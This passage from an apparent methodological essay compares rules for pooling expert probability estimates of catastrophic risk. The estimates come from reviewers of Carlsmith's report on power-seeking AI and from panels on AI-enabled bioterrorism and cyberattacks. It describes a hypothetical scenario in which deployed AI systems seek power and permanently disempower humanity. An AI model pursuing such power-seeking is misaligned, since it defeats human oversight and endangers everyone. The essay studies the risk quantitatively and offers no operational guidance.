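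This survey is close to a real test with seed questions. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes, using a rule that rewards accurate and informative quantiles. The best-scoring fifth of the panel was ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. The survey also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

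| | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% |
| Best-scoring fifth | 0.18% | 0.01% to 0.725% |

Keeping only the best scorers would lower the median by 40%. That change is small compared with the disagreement among them, as the middle half of their estimates spans a factor of about 70. After learning the trial's results, the best scorers lowered their median to 0.10%, and the full group lowered theirs to 0.2%.

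The trial covered only one part of the problem. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% succeeded without them, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. So two people could agree completely about the trial and still disagree about most of what determines the risk.

In a larger test, accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of risk than inaccurate ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022 to forecast threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of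 long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

If scores are unrelated to risk estimates, putting all the weight on the best scorer is no better than picking an expert at random. For the five-expert panel, a random pick would average 2.2%, the same as the linear pool, but it would give 1% or less four times out of five.

The correlation may be missing partly because the tournament hardly separated good forecasters from bad ones. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than selecting the more accurate forecasters could have.

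On the questions about AI progress, however, specialists did better than superforecasters, though both groups were too skeptical. Across four questions, three about benchmarks and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Specialists had put the probability that AI would reach a gold medal score at the Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters had put it at 2.3%.

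Questions about AI progress would therefore shift weight from superforecasters to specialists, while questions like those about the laboratory trial would shift it the other way. Both kinds are relevant to AI risk, and an analyst could not choose between them without already having a view about what makes AI dangerous. The analyst could use a mixture, as Hanea and Nane recommend when a subject involves several disciplines, but the weights would still depend on the number of questions of each kind.

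### Testing simulated experts

Language models can answer hundreds of seed questions without getting tired, which removes one of the main obstacles to testing a panel. Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated Delphi panel of five expert personas on AI agents' success rates in three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others and a description of the agents.

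Lorenz and Fritz used two leading models from 2025, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the hidden rates. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' rates. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The models were therefore using knowledge about the agents, not just patterns in the numbers.

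The panelists were less good at judging their own uncertainty. They gave a range of plausible values with each estimate, and the true rate fell inside it in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. The test also differs greatly from the target question, since an agent's success rate on a benchmark is a common and measurable quantity. Estimating it well is little evidence that a model can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

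A simulated panel may also be less varied than it seems. Before any feedback, different personas on the same model differed by about 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but that between models was still 4.4. Five personas of one model are therefore a poor substitute for five experts, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

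Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with three human panels and found agreement on most quantities. They count this only as supporting evidence, because the human experts may be wrong. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, the two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so a simulated panel could not have matched both.

SaferAI relied more heavily on such comparisons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the simulated experts' probabilities for one ransomware scenario were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps carried through to the total, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times higher. SaferAI also had a cybersecurity expert review all the simulated estimates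 for implausible values, but neither check compared the estimates with real outcomes.

SaferAI also checked whether its nine human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, on the premise that someone who disagrees with well-informed colleagues should be less certain. It calculated the rank correlation between range width and distance from the average for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

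These figures are calculated without any true values, so they don't measure calibration. Even if the whole group is wrong, an expert can score well by being confident when agreeing with it and cautious when disagreeing. An expert who has better information on a few questions, and rightly gives different answers from the group with narrow ranges, will score badly. SaferAI also notes that all the experts might be far from the true value.

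A rank correlation also ignores the absolute width of the ranges. If an expert made every range ten times narrower, the correlation would stay the same because the order of the widths would not change. In the classical model, the same change would leave many true values outside the ranges and could reduce the expert's weight to zero.

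## How far apart the rules land on real AI panels

The answers on the invented five-expert panel are exactly a factor of ten apart. Real answers are less regular, so the twelve published reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI make a better test. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, asked the reviewers for the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity.

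| Reviewer | Estimate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | −15.42 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | below 0.001% | −11.51 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | −5.52 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | −5.29 |
| David Wallace | 2% | −3.89 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | −3.89 |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | −3.32 |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | −2.31 |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | −1.99 |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | −0.85 |
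| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | 0.62 |
| Nate Soares | above 77% | 1.21 |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Thorstad doubted that humans would lose power permanently. Soares expected society to respond so incompetently that people could fail even if the technical problem was not very hard. Most reviewers also gave a probability for each step of Carlsmith's argument, so an analyst must also decide when to multiply and when to pool.

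The reviews date from 2021 to 2023, so they are not a guide to what these people think now. Nanda more recently put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, but that is a different outcome from Carlsmith's, so the two figures do not show whether he has changed his mind. The reviews still show how the rules treat a real disagreement. The calculations below use 0.001% and 77% for the two reviewers who gave only a bound.

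| Rule | All twelve | Without the two lowest | Without the two highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 16.8% | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Median | 2.75% | 6.25% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.28% | 7.4% | 0.45% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 | 0.15% | 2.2% | 0.03% |

Across all twelve reviewers, the linear pool is 13 times the geometric mean of odds and more than 100 times the extremized figure. With a limit of 1%, the first three rules would put the risk above the limit and extremizing would put it below.

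### How much a few reviewers matter

Kokotajlo's and Soares's answers make up about 70% of the linear pool. If the six least worried reviewers had all answered zero, the pool would have fallen only from 16.8% to 16.4%. The two lowest answers have the most influence on the geometric mean of odds because they account for just over half of the sum of the log-odds. Leaving out those two answers raises the geometric mean almost sixfold, but raises the linear pool by only a fifth.

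Leaving out the two highest answers divides both figures by about 2.8. The linear pool is therefore sensitive to the highest answers in this panel, while the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and the lowest.

One of the two lowest answers may also be a mistake. According to a note in the public summary of the reviews, the anonymous computer scientist who gave it possibly misread one of Carlsmith's premises. Without that reviewer, the geometric mean of odds would nearly double to 2.4%, and the linear pool would rise from 16.8% to 18.3%.

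Bounds cause a similar problem. "Below 0.001%" could mean 0.0009% or one in a billion, and the latter would lower the geometric mean of odds from 1.28% to 0.60% without noticeably changing the linear pool. If Soares's "above 77%" meant 95%, the linear pool would rise to 18.3% and the geometric mean of odds to 1.5%. An analyst can avoid this by asking for a number, but a person who thinks a risk is negligible may not have one.

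### The median

Most AI forecasting studies report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of answers is even. The middle two reviewers answered 2% and 3.5%, so the median is 2.75%. On the five-expert panel the median is 0.1%, almost the same as the geometric mean of odds, because its answers are evenly spaced on a log scale.

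The median depends on how many answers lie on each side of it, but not on how far away they are. Thorstad could have answered zero, and Soares could have answered 100%, without changing it. The analyst does not need to replace zeros with a small positive number, and a careless or dishonest answer has little effect. That is useful in large studies such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants recalled colleagues who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

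With an odd number of experts, the median also shares some advantages of the geometric mean of odds. Its probabilities of the catastrophe happening and not happening add up to one. If every expert multiplies their odds by ten after seeing a test result, the median odds also rise tenfold, so the analyst gets the same answer by pooling before or after the update.

But the median fails the marginalization test badly. In the earlier example, where exactly one of events A, B and C must happen, the median for each is 25%, so they total only 75%, even lower than with the geometric mean of odds.

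Someone who sees the panel as a mixture of rival models would also object to the median. If each of the twelve reviewers has a one-in-twelve chance of being right, the two highest answers alone contribute 11.8 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, while the median is only 2.75%.

In a small panel split into two camps, the median can jump when one person joins or leaves. Suppose six experts answer 0.1% and five answer 20%, so the median is 0.1%. If another expert joins and answers 20%, the median becomes 10.05%, a figure nobody on the panel gave. If a second joins and answers 20%, it becomes 20%. The linear pool would go from 9.1% to 10.1% and then to 10.8%.

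The Forecasting Research Institute's project had eleven concerned participants and eleven skeptics. If every skeptic's answer was lower than every concerned participant's, adding one skeptic would make the overall median equal to the highest skeptic's answer, and adding one concerned participant instead would make it equal to the lowest concerned answer. The institute reported a separate median for each group, which avoids this problem but leaves two figures instead of one.

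### How the gap grows with the spread

A simple formula gives the gap between the average and the geometric mean when experts' answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Let s be the standard deviation of the answers in orders of magnitude, so that when s is 1, about two thirds of the experts are within a factor of ten of the middle. Then

average ÷ geometric mean = exp(2.65 × s²)

This comes from a standard result about the lognormal distribution. If the natural logarithms of the answers have mean m and standard deviation σ, the geometric mean is e^m and the average is e^(m + σ²/2), so the ratio of the average to the geometric mean is e^(σ²/2). An order of magnitude is 2.303 natural log units, so σ = 2.303 × s and σ²/2 = 2.65 × s². The formula uses the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is close to the geometric mean of odds when all the probabilities are small.

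Because s is squared, the gap grows very quickly as s increases. This table's last column shows the gap for a panel of twelve whose answers sit at the average positions for a sample of twelve from the same bell curve.

| Spread (s) | Gap from the formula | Gap on a typical panel of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 14 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | 390 | 29 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 170 |

The columns differ because the average depends on a few very high answers that a small panel is unlikely to include. When s is 1, half of the average comes from the roughly one expert in 94 who answers more than 200 times the geometric mean. When s is 1.5, half of the average comes from about one expert in 3,600. A very large panel would include these people, but a panel of twelve will usually have none. If it does include one, its average will be far higher than that of a typical panel.

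The 100% ceiling on answers also limits the gap. If the geometric mean is 1% and s is 1, then under the formula half of the average would have to come from experts who answer more than 200%. Real answers cannot exceed 100%, so the average here can be at most 100 times the geometric mean. The formula works best for large panels and very small probabilities.

Both limits affect the reviewer panel. Its s is about 2, so the formula gives a gap of around 40,000, but the real gap is 13. Without the two reviewers who gave the lowest estimates, s for the remaining ten is 0.8, and the formula gives 5.8 against a real gap of 2.7. On the five-expert panel, s is 1.6, and the formula gives about 750 against a real gap of 22.

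The formula is therefore more useful for judging whether the choice of rule matters than for predicting the size of the gap. If s is 0.5 or less, the average and the geometric mean differ by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a model of AI catastrophe. If s is 1 or more, the choice of rule can change the combined probability by a factor of ten.

In most published AI panels, the low answers extend much further from the median than the high ones do, which pulls the geometric mean below the median. If the answers followed a bell curve, the two would be equal. The reviewers' geometric mean of odds is less than half their median.

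### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each was randomly assigned one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| Wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
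| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean is two to three times the median in every row, so a newspaper could report either "5%" or "16%" from the same 1,321 answers to the first question. The second question should get a lower answer than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause extinction. Yet its median is twice as high, and its mean is a fifth higher. The median probably rose more partly because many people answer in round numbers, and 10% is the next round number after 5%.

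Katja Grace, who leads the survey, addresses doubts about its median in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and critics have suggested that unconcerned researchers stopped when they reached the extinction questions. Grace replies that very few people stopped there. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out before the end and another 5% had skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

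The mean would hold up almost as well under this kind of loss. If a missing twentieth of the respondents had all answered one in a billion, including them would lower the mean from 16.2% to 15.4%, but the geometric mean of odds from 5% to 2.1%. A low response rate is therefore a practical reason to avoid the geometric mean, whatever its theoretical merits.

None of this reasoning addresses the 85% who did not take part. Grace argues that concern about AI does not explain the result, because the invitation did not mention risk and respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said the results were coming soon.

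The gap between pooling rules is smaller when most people give high answers, because no answer can exceed 100%. At an event in February 2026, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### Panels on biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports medians. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

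The Forecasting Research Institute's summary shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval measures how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how widely the experts' opinions range. For 46 answers, such an interval runs roughly from the 17th lowest to the 30th lowest, so 32 experts would normally be outside it. It gets narrower as a panel grows, even if the experts disagree just as much.

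The median can also rise fivefold when most experts expect a much smaller increase. Suppose three experts start at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and their answers change to 1.5%, 0.4% and 1.6% if AI passes the test. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the experts' own estimates rise by factors of 15, 1.3 and 1.6. The geometric mean of the estimates rises by a factor of 3.2, the same as the geometric mean of the three increases.

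The survey by Parry and colleagues had the same median of 0.3%, but it gives a better idea of how much people disagree about this risk because the range of its middle half of answers (0.005% to 1%) is public. The middle half of a bell curve spans about 1.35 standard deviations, so this 200-fold range implies an s of about 1.7. The answers are lopsided, though, with the lower quartile at 1/60 of the median and the upper quartile at only about three times the median.

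These published figures show that the linear pool is above 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters answered at least 1%, and another quarter answered between 0.3% and 1%, so the average is at least 0.325% even if everyone else answered zero. It could be much higher, because it depends on the top few answers, which the quartiles leave out. One forecaster who answered 50% would add 0.65 percentage points to the average of all 77, more than twice the median.

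After the forecasters learned the laboratory trial's results and saw each other's forecasts, the middle half of their answers spanned a much narrower range. The pooling rules give more similar results when answers are closer together, so showing experts the same evidence can make the choice of rule matter less even when the median hardly moves.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The answers in the 2022 tournament were just as far apart. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists. Across both groups, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, a range of about 390,000-fold. The middle 90% of a bell curve spans 3.29 standard deviations, so this range again implies an s of 1.7.

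At least one participant in twenty answered 37% or more, so the average must be at least 1.85%, about five times the superforecasters' median. These percentiles leave out seven people who answered exactly zero, and the geometric mean would need a small positive floor in place of those zeros. If all 169 participants had answered, lowering the floor from one in a million to one in a billion would reduce the geometric mean of odds by about a quarter, a much smaller effect than on the five-expert panel.

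The question's format could matter more than the choice of pooling rule. In a companion survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one format and one in 15 million with another. The formats differed in their examples of probabilities and in whether people answered in percentages or odds. This 750,000-fold difference is larger than the difference between the results of any two pooling rules on the reviewer panel.

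### Medians of ranges

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI modeled the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group will engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. Righetti gave a 90% range for each estimate and asked six subject experts and five superforecasters for their own estimates.

| Yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker | Righetti | Reviewers |
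|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

Righetti combined the reviewers' answers by taking separate medians of their low, central and high estimates. The resulting range shows how uncertain a typical reviewer is, but not how much the reviewers disagree. If three reviewers give ranges of 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1% to 1%, and 10% to 50%, the combined range is 0.1% to 1%, the same as if all three had given that range.

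A linear pool of the reviewers' distributions would have shown their disagreement. The similar central figures in the table still give some support to Righetti's model, but eleven people could produce those figures while disagreeing by several orders of magnitude.

The same question about means and medians applies within one person's estimate of deaths. Righetti put expected deaths at 2,000 a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI help. He valued the difference, 12,000 deaths, at about $100 billion, which he identified as the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians were 2,000 and 8,000. At the same value per death, their difference is about $50 billion, half that level.

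But both of Righetti's figures are medians of simulated results, with 90% ranges of 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000. An expected number of deaths is normally a mean, which is well above the median in distributions this lopsided. If the ranges are roughly lognormal, s is about 0.7 and the means are about four times higher by the formula. The difference would then be nearly 50,000 deaths a year, or about $400 billion.

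### Pooling base rates instead of experts

The same rules can combine historical base rates when there are no experts to ask. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, collects base rates for what might happen when AI surpasses human intelligence. One set covers the share of other species' resources that a newly dominant species takes over within 50 years, adjusted for the faster pace of AI. The figures range from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted average is 5.99%, about 425 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. Both results describe how much an AI might control, not the probability of a catastrophe.

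The very low figures depend partly on which species are included in the comparison. About half of large land animal species went extinct after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also counts the other seven great ape species, which have caused no known extinctions, so he divides 50% by eight to get 6.25%. Dividing by 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. The average of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%, and their geometric mean of odds is 4.0%. Adding a still broader group would hardly affect the 50% figure's contribution to the total, but it would lower the geometric mean again.

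Some of the geometric means need checking. In one set of figures, on the chance that a current AI system kills eight billion people, the geometric mean is 0.139% but the highest figure is 0.104%, and no weighted mean can exceed the largest number being averaged. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and asks readers not to treat it as the last word.

For extinction caused by AI within 50 years, he pooled the sets themselves and got 3.75% with the weighted average and 0.032% with the weighted geometric mean. His summary reports both results as a mean of "~0.03%-4%".

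## Pooling before or after multiplying the steps

The last section pooled the reviewers' overall estimates of Joe Carlsmith's scenario. Most reviewers also estimated the probability of each step in his argument, so an analyst could instead pool the estimates for each step and then multiply the pooled figures. Changing the order can alter the result more than changing the pooling rule.

Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six steps, with 2070 as the deadline:

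1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage.
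5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a figure for every step, each on the condition that the earlier steps had happened.

| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
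| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
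| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |

An analyst can multiply across each row and pool the products, or pool each column and multiply the six results.

| Rule | Multiply, then pool | Pool each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.35% | 4.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 | 0.16% | 5.6% |
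| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The linear pool is about eight times the geometric mean of odds if the analyst multiplies the steps first, but only 1.2 times as high if the analyst pools each step first. Extremizing lowers the geometric mean of odds from 1.35% to 0.16% when the analyst multiplies first, but raises it from 4.6% to 5.6% when the analyst pools first. The pooled answers to four of the six steps are above 50%, so extremizing pushes them towards 100%.

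The median is higher when the steps are pooled before multiplying because most reviewers gave at least one low answer, which pulls down their own product but has little effect on the median answer for that step. The median answers for the six steps are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, and no reviewer gave that set of answers.

### Why averaging each step lowers the result

Suppose a scenario has two steps. One expert gives 80% to each and another gives 20% to each. Their products are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging the experts' estimates first gives 50% for each step and a product of 25%.

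The difference of nine percentage points is the covariance of the experts' answers, a measure of how far experts who are high on one step are also high on the other. For two steps,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

If the first expert had answered 80% and 20%, and the second 20% and 80%, both products would be 16%, while averaging each step before multiplying would still give 25%. The covariance would be the difference, minus nine percentage points. If the answers to the two steps were uncorrelated across the experts, averaging before or after multiplying would give the same result.

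Reviewers who gave high or low answers on one step tended to do the same on the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland are above the panel's average on all six steps, and Garfinkel is below it on five. The two highest reviewers account for about 73% of the 11.2%. Without them, the linear pool is 3.9% if the analyst multiplies the steps first and 2.8% if the analyst pools them first, so the gap shrinks from twofold to 1.4-fold.

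Longer chains can widen the gap between pooling before and after multiplying. If one forecaster gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%, their products are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Averaging their estimates for each step first gives 54.5% per step and a product of 2.6%.

### Why the geometric mean of odds rises

Whether pooling comes before or after multiplying the steps, the geometric mean of probabilities is the ninth root of all 54 answers multiplied together. The order matters for the geometric mean of odds because that method also rescales the probabilities that something will and won't happen so that they add up to 100%.

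For step 5, the geometric mean is 31.8% for the probability that the step holds and 33.3% for the probability that it doesn't. These add up to only 65%, so rescaling them to total 100% raises the pooled probability that the step holds from 31.8% to 48.8%. Pooling each step before multiplying involves six such increases, which together multiply the result by about 3.9, while multiplying first involves only one, of about 13%.

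The increase is largest for the steps on which the experts disagree most. Steps 3 and 5 are the most disputed because Thorstad's answers to them are 0.1% and 0.5%, and rescaling these two steps multiplies the result by 2.3. Without Thorstad, the geometric mean of odds is 5.2% if the analyst multiplies the steps first and 10.1% if the analyst pools them first, so the gap falls from 3.4-fold to twofold.

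A third option is to apply a logarithmic pool to all seven outcomes of the chain, which can stop at any of its six steps or run to the end. This gives the catastrophe a probability of 1.8%. The method is externally Bayesian on the whole chain, but its result differs from the 1.35% given by pooling only the probability of catastrophe, because a logarithmic pool depends on how the analyst divides the safe outcomes.

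### Weights that make the two orders agree

An analyst who uses the linear pool can get one answer from both orders by changing the experts' weights at each step. Let aᵢ be expert i's probability for the first step, bᵢ the same expert's probability for the second step if the first happens, and wᵢ the expert's original weight. The pooled probability of the second step should be

B = (w₁a₁b₁ + w₂a₂b₂ + … + wₙaₙbₙ) / (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

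This is a weighted average of the experts' answers to the second step, with weights proportional to wᵢaᵢ. The denominator is the pooled probability of the first step, so multiplying B by it leaves the numerator, which is the linear pool of the experts' products. For the third step, the weights are proportional to wᵢaᵢbᵢ. At every step, an expert's weight is proportional to their original weight multiplied by the probability they gave to all the earlier steps happening.

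| Step | Plain average | Average with conditional weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

These weights follow from Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of an institution that survives for 20 years. If a chain reaches step 6, the experts who thought it would get there gain weight relative to those who thought it would not, because they predicted better. Kokotajlo's weight rises from 11% at the first step to 41% at the sixth. Thorstad's falls to about one in five million, so the 98% that Thorstad gave to step 6 has almost no effect.

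The weights matter to anyone planning for a single step. Suppose a government wants to know how likely humanity is to permanently lose power if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The plain average for step 5 is 53%, but the linear pool implies 74%, because the damage would be a reason to trust the worried reviewers more.

Averaging each expert's product requires every expert to answer every step. If a panel asks cybersecurity specialists about some steps and AI researchers about others, no expert has a product to average, so the analyst has to pool the answers to each step and then multiply. The result is still a valid set of probabilities, because a conditional probability can take any value from 0% to 100% whatever the other steps' probabilities are. In the earlier example, by contrast, taking each specialist's figure for their own subject produced a total of 102%.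 But the analyst cannot see whether people who worry about one step also tend to worry about the next, and multiplying the pooled answers assumes no such tendency.

### One expert at a time: SaferAI's method

SaferAI's 2025 method for modeling AI risk avoids the problem by keeping each expert's answers together. Murray and colleagues describe the risk from a type of cyberattack as the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The probability of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious software.

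For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The calculation then has four stages:

1. A program fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers on each factor. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and can lean heavily to either side. For quantities it uses the PERT distribution, a stretched version of the beta with a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6.
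2. The program picks one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
3. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and combines them into a total.
4. It repeats the second and third stages many times and collects the totals.

Murray and colleagues draw all the factors from one expert at a time because the experts' answers are correlated. The resulting totals form a mixture of the experts' distributions for the total risk, so their average is an equal-weight linear pool taken after multiplying. If each of the nine reviewers had given exact figures instead of ranges, this method would produce an average of 11.2%, while picking a new expert for every step would produce 5.6%.

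The fitting stage matters because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, or mode, instead of the mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns that combining modes directly is statistically unsound. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 10%, with a 90% range of about 3% to 36%. A beta distribution with that mode and range has a mean of 16.7%. For a chain of four such steps, multiplying the best guesses gives 0.01%, while multiplying the means gives 0.077%, so using best guesses would understate this expert's own estimate by a factor of almost eight before any pooling.

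SaferAI asks each expert to estimate the probability of a step, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. Every step is necessary, so completing one implies completing all the earlier ones, and the question does not need to list them. The experts also make their estimates for an AI system with a given benchmark score. This removes some of the correlation between steps, because experts who disagree about how capable future AI will be can still agree about what a particular system could do.

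Some correlation remains within each expert's answers. An expert might be unsure whether AI is useful to criminals at all, and think that each of four steps has a 60% chance of success if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the expert considers both cases equally likely, each step averages 40%, and drawing the steps separately gives an average of 2.6% for the chain. Drawing them together, so that all four are at 20% or all four are at 60%, gives an average of 6.6%. The program draws each factor separately once it has picked an expert, so it would give the lower figure unless the model includes a shared cause.

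Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out links between factors. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but the model does not link the number of attempts to the chance of success. Murray and colleagues could have represented such links with statistical tools called copulas, but left them out to keep the model simple. A copula would also need estimates of how strongly the factors move together, and experts may be no better at judging that.

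Since the method is a linear pool, the highest estimates have the most influence. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the average total risk from the human experts was above the 75th percentile of the simulated totals because a small share of those totals were very high. The average alone would hide this, but the method keeps the full distribution.

When Murray and colleagues tested language models as estimators, they took the arithmetic mean of five personas' answers to each question. Multiplying those means would be pooling step by step. The order matters less for SaferAI's simulated experts than for its human ones, because the simulated experts disagreed less, and pooling before or after multiplying gives similar results when a panel mostly agrees.

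### Models that combine the steps one at a time

Many risk models use a single number for each step, so they need a pooled estimate for every step before the steps are multiplied. Anterola and colleagues, in their work on common safety thresholds, use a grid of cyberattack phases against attack types. Each cell holds the probability that a phase succeeds if the earlier ones have, and the product of a column is the probability that the attack succeeds. They set the figures themselves, so they did not need to pool expert estimates. If they later replace these figures with expert estimates, averaging cell by cell would lose the correlation between steps.

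Anterola and colleagues also note that their model ignores correlation between phases and uses the same probabilities for skilled and unskilled attackers. Ignoring these differences in skill causes an error of the same kind, even if all the experts agree. Suppose half of all attackers have an 80% chance at each of four phases and the other half have a 20% chance. Averaging the two groups first gives 50% for each phase and 6.25% for the whole attack. Multiplying first gives success rates of 41% and 0.16%, which average 20.6%. The first method gives a lower figure because it doesn't account for the same skilled attackers being more likely to succeed at every phase.

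The error reverses direction when any one of several methods is enough to succeed. In the model by Anterola and colleagues, an attacker can get into a network through phishing (tricking someone into giving access) or through a software vulnerability. If these methods have probabilities p and q of working, the probability of getting in is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If one expert gives 10% to both methods and another gives 80% to both, their totals are 19% and 96%, which average 57.5%. Averaging each method first gives 45% for both, for a total of 69.8%.

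When the same experts give higher probabilities for every part, applying a linear pool to each part before combining them gives too low a figure for a chain of steps and too high a figure for a set of alternatives. A model with both structures could err in either direction. Combining each expert's own answers before pooling removes the error in both cases.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

A 2022 dispute over the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* centered on whether to pool estimates before or after multiplying the steps. Its author, posting as Froolow, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The essay put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, given that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). The Future Fund's central figure was 15%.

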